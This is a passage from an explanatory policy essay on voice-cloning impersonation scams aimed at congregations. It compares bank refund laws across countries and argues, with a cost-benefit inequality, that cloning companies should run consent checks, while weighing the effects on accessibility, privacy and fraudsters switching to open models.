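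Some countries require banks to repay victims. Since October 2024, banks in the United Kingdom have had to refund most customers whom a fraudster tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost. The rule also covers small charities, so a parish treasurer who paid a false roofing contractor could claim. Victims don't have to show how the impostor produced the voice, which is the hardest question in most cases of this kind. But the rule does not cover gift cards or transfers abroad, and a bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent.

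The EU has chosen a narrower rule. Under a payments regulation that legislators agreed on in November 2025, banks will have to refund customers deceived by someone posing as the bank. A customer deceived by someone posing as a bishop would not qualify. The regulation will also let banks recover money from platforms that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Australia passed a law in February 2025 that can require banks, phone companies and platforms to prevent and disrupt scams, once the government has designated each industry.

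### Who can sue or be repaid

A person's chances depend on whether they lost money, a reputation or only the use of their own voice:

| | Leader whose voice was copied | Member who paid | Community |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Can sue under some state likeness laws, or for defamation | Can sue the impostor; banks rarely have to refund a payment the customer made | Can sue over misuse of its name |
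| United Kingdom | Data protection or libel; no general right over one's likeness | Bank refund for most domestic transfers | Bank refund if a small charity made the payment |
| European Union | Data protection claim, and national laws on personal image | Refund only if the impostor posed as the bank, once the new rules apply | Can report the content to the platform |

A leader can sue most easily when the forger is known and has damaged the leader's reputation. Eric Eiswert could sue Darien because police had identified Darien as the forger. An archbishop whose voice a stranger used in a few phone calls may have a good claim but nobody to sue. The cloning company is easier to find, which is one reason victims' lawyers want it to be legally liable.

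In the United States, the member who lost the money often has the weakest position. Federal law requires banks to refund electronic transfers that a thief made without the customer's permission, but not transfers that the customer was tricked into making. The woman in Grimes County bought the gift cards herself, so her bank probably owed her nothing. Her church could choose to repay her, but it is not responsible for the loss just because the impostor used the pastor's name.

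The community itself has missed out on donations, but it would be hard to prove that members would have given that money to the parish. No fund compensates a congregation for becoming more suspicious.

### The argument for a duty to check consent

Consumer advocates argue that cloning companies should bear more of this burden. Consumer Federation of America (2026) says Speechify should answer for failing to take "reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm". In full, the argument runs like this:

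1. Developers can foresee that some customers will copy people without consent in order to deceive others.
2. They can prevent a worthwhile share of this cheaply.
3. They profit from the service that makes it possible.
4. The people who are harmed cannot protect themselves.
5. Developers therefore ought to check consent before they copy a voice.

The claim about foreseeability is hard to dispute. Speechify's terms forbid deceptive clones, so the company has thought of them, and Consumer Reports had publicly criticised its consent check more than a year before the 2026 complaint. A cloning service can also ask whether the person being cloned agreed, because each request is to reproduce one particular person. That distinguishes it from phone makers and email providers, which also foresee fraud but whose products carry whatever their users say.

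Scam losses have risen since generative AI became commercially available, but complaints that mention AI account for only a small part of the losses reported to the FBI. Advocates sometimes overstate the harm, as when Winters (2026) of the Consumer Federation told a Senate committee that losses had "absolutely exploded" over that period. Even small losses would justify a duty to prevent this fraud, as long as prevention costs little enough.

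Whether prevention is cheap enough can be put as an inequality. Let c be the cost of a consent check for each clone, p the share of clones that customers would use for fraud, L the average loss and s the share of that fraud which the check prevents. The check is worth its cost when

c < p × s × L.

For illustration, suppose the check costs 50 cents in computing and customers' time, the average loss is $1,200 (what the parishioner in Hanover lost) and the check prevents 30% of the fraud. The check then pays for itself if p, the share of clones used for fraud, is above 0.5 / (0.3 × 1,200), or one in 720. Companies have not published p, but answers to Senator Hassan's questions would help outsiders estimate it. Descript already asked for a spoken statement in 2025, so the cost evidently does not make a service unworkable.

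It is fair to ask a company that sells voice cloning to pay for checks against fraud, because it can spread the cost over all its customers, whereas a victim bears the whole loss alone. This argument does not apply to a university team that gives its model away. The company's profit from fraud is the weakest reason for requiring checks, since fraudsters probably bring in a tiny part of its revenue.

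A pastor who speaks in public cannot avoid the risk of being copied, while a member who is asked for money can partly protect themselves by calling back or paying only through a known account. This suggests that developers owe their clearest duty to the person whose voice is copied, even if no one loses money.

### People who cannot read a consent sentence

A strict rule would hurt some of the people who benefit most from cloning. ElevenLabs says its technology restores the voices of people who lost them to accident or illness. These people cannot read a new sentence aloud in their old voices, and family videos may be the only samples. For them, a service could instead accept confirmation from a clinician or have an employee speak with the customer by video. Consumer Reports suggests that companies consider supervising cloning instead of leaving customers to do it alone. This costs more than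 an automatic check, but few customers would need it.

Other lawful uses fit the rule more easily. Justin Lester could have read a sentence before building his AI double, and so could an imam who wants his sermons in another language. Satire is harder to allow, because the politicians they imitate would never consent. A law could exempt clear parody, though this would lead to some disputes about what counts as clear.

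Identity checks threaten privacy more than consent checks do. A service that collects passports creates a target for thieves, and it shuts out people with good reasons for anonymity, such as dissidents or victims of domestic abuse. Voice comparison also uses sensitive data, and people can't change their voice after a leak the way they change a password. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect a voiceprint without written consent. A service could reduce the risk of a leak by deleting the consent recording's embedding after the comparison. For a low-priced tool, a consent check with a payment card on file seems a better balance than a passport scan.

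### Displacement to open models

The strongest objection is that a determined criminal will download a model that checks nothing. In the inequality above, s counts only fraud that the check prevents, so it falls when fraudsters switch to such a model. If nine in ten of the fraudsters whom the check would otherwise have stopped switch to an open model, s drops from 30% to 3%, and the check is worthwhile only if more than one clone in 72 would be used for fraud.

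It is unknown how many would switch. Professional gangs, like those who may have called the Spanish convents, have the skill and the motive, but a colleague with a grudge may not bother. The objection therefore weakens the case for expensive controls on hosted services more than the case for a cheap one. It also counts against holding a company liable for every fraud committed with its product, because a careful company would then pay for frauds by customers who deceived it, while the publisher of an open model would pay nothing. A duty to run a working consent check, with liability for companies that only pretend to run one, would avoid this problem.

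### The firms with more control

Platforms and payment firms can stop frauds that a voice-cloning company never sees. A rule for voice generators would not have helped the church members who lost money to a fraudulent email, but a bank or gift card seller might have helped them by delaying an unusual payment.

Brookman argues that platforms spend too little on moderation because Section 230 protects them and because some earn advertising money from the fraud itself. Under refund rules like Britain's, banks save money whenever they stop a fraudulent payment, but platforms face no equally direct pressure to remove an impersonation of a priest. Since May 2026, US law has required platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. It sets no such deadline for a deepfake video of a priest asking for money.

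For fraud, the most effective duties probably fall on the firms that move the money, followed by the platforms that carry the message. The order changes when the forger wants to damage a reputation. The Pikesville recording didn't involve a payment, so no bank could have stopped it, and the clip had already spread by the time a platform could have investigated. Only the company behind the cloning website could have asked Eric Eiswert for his consent before the recording existed.
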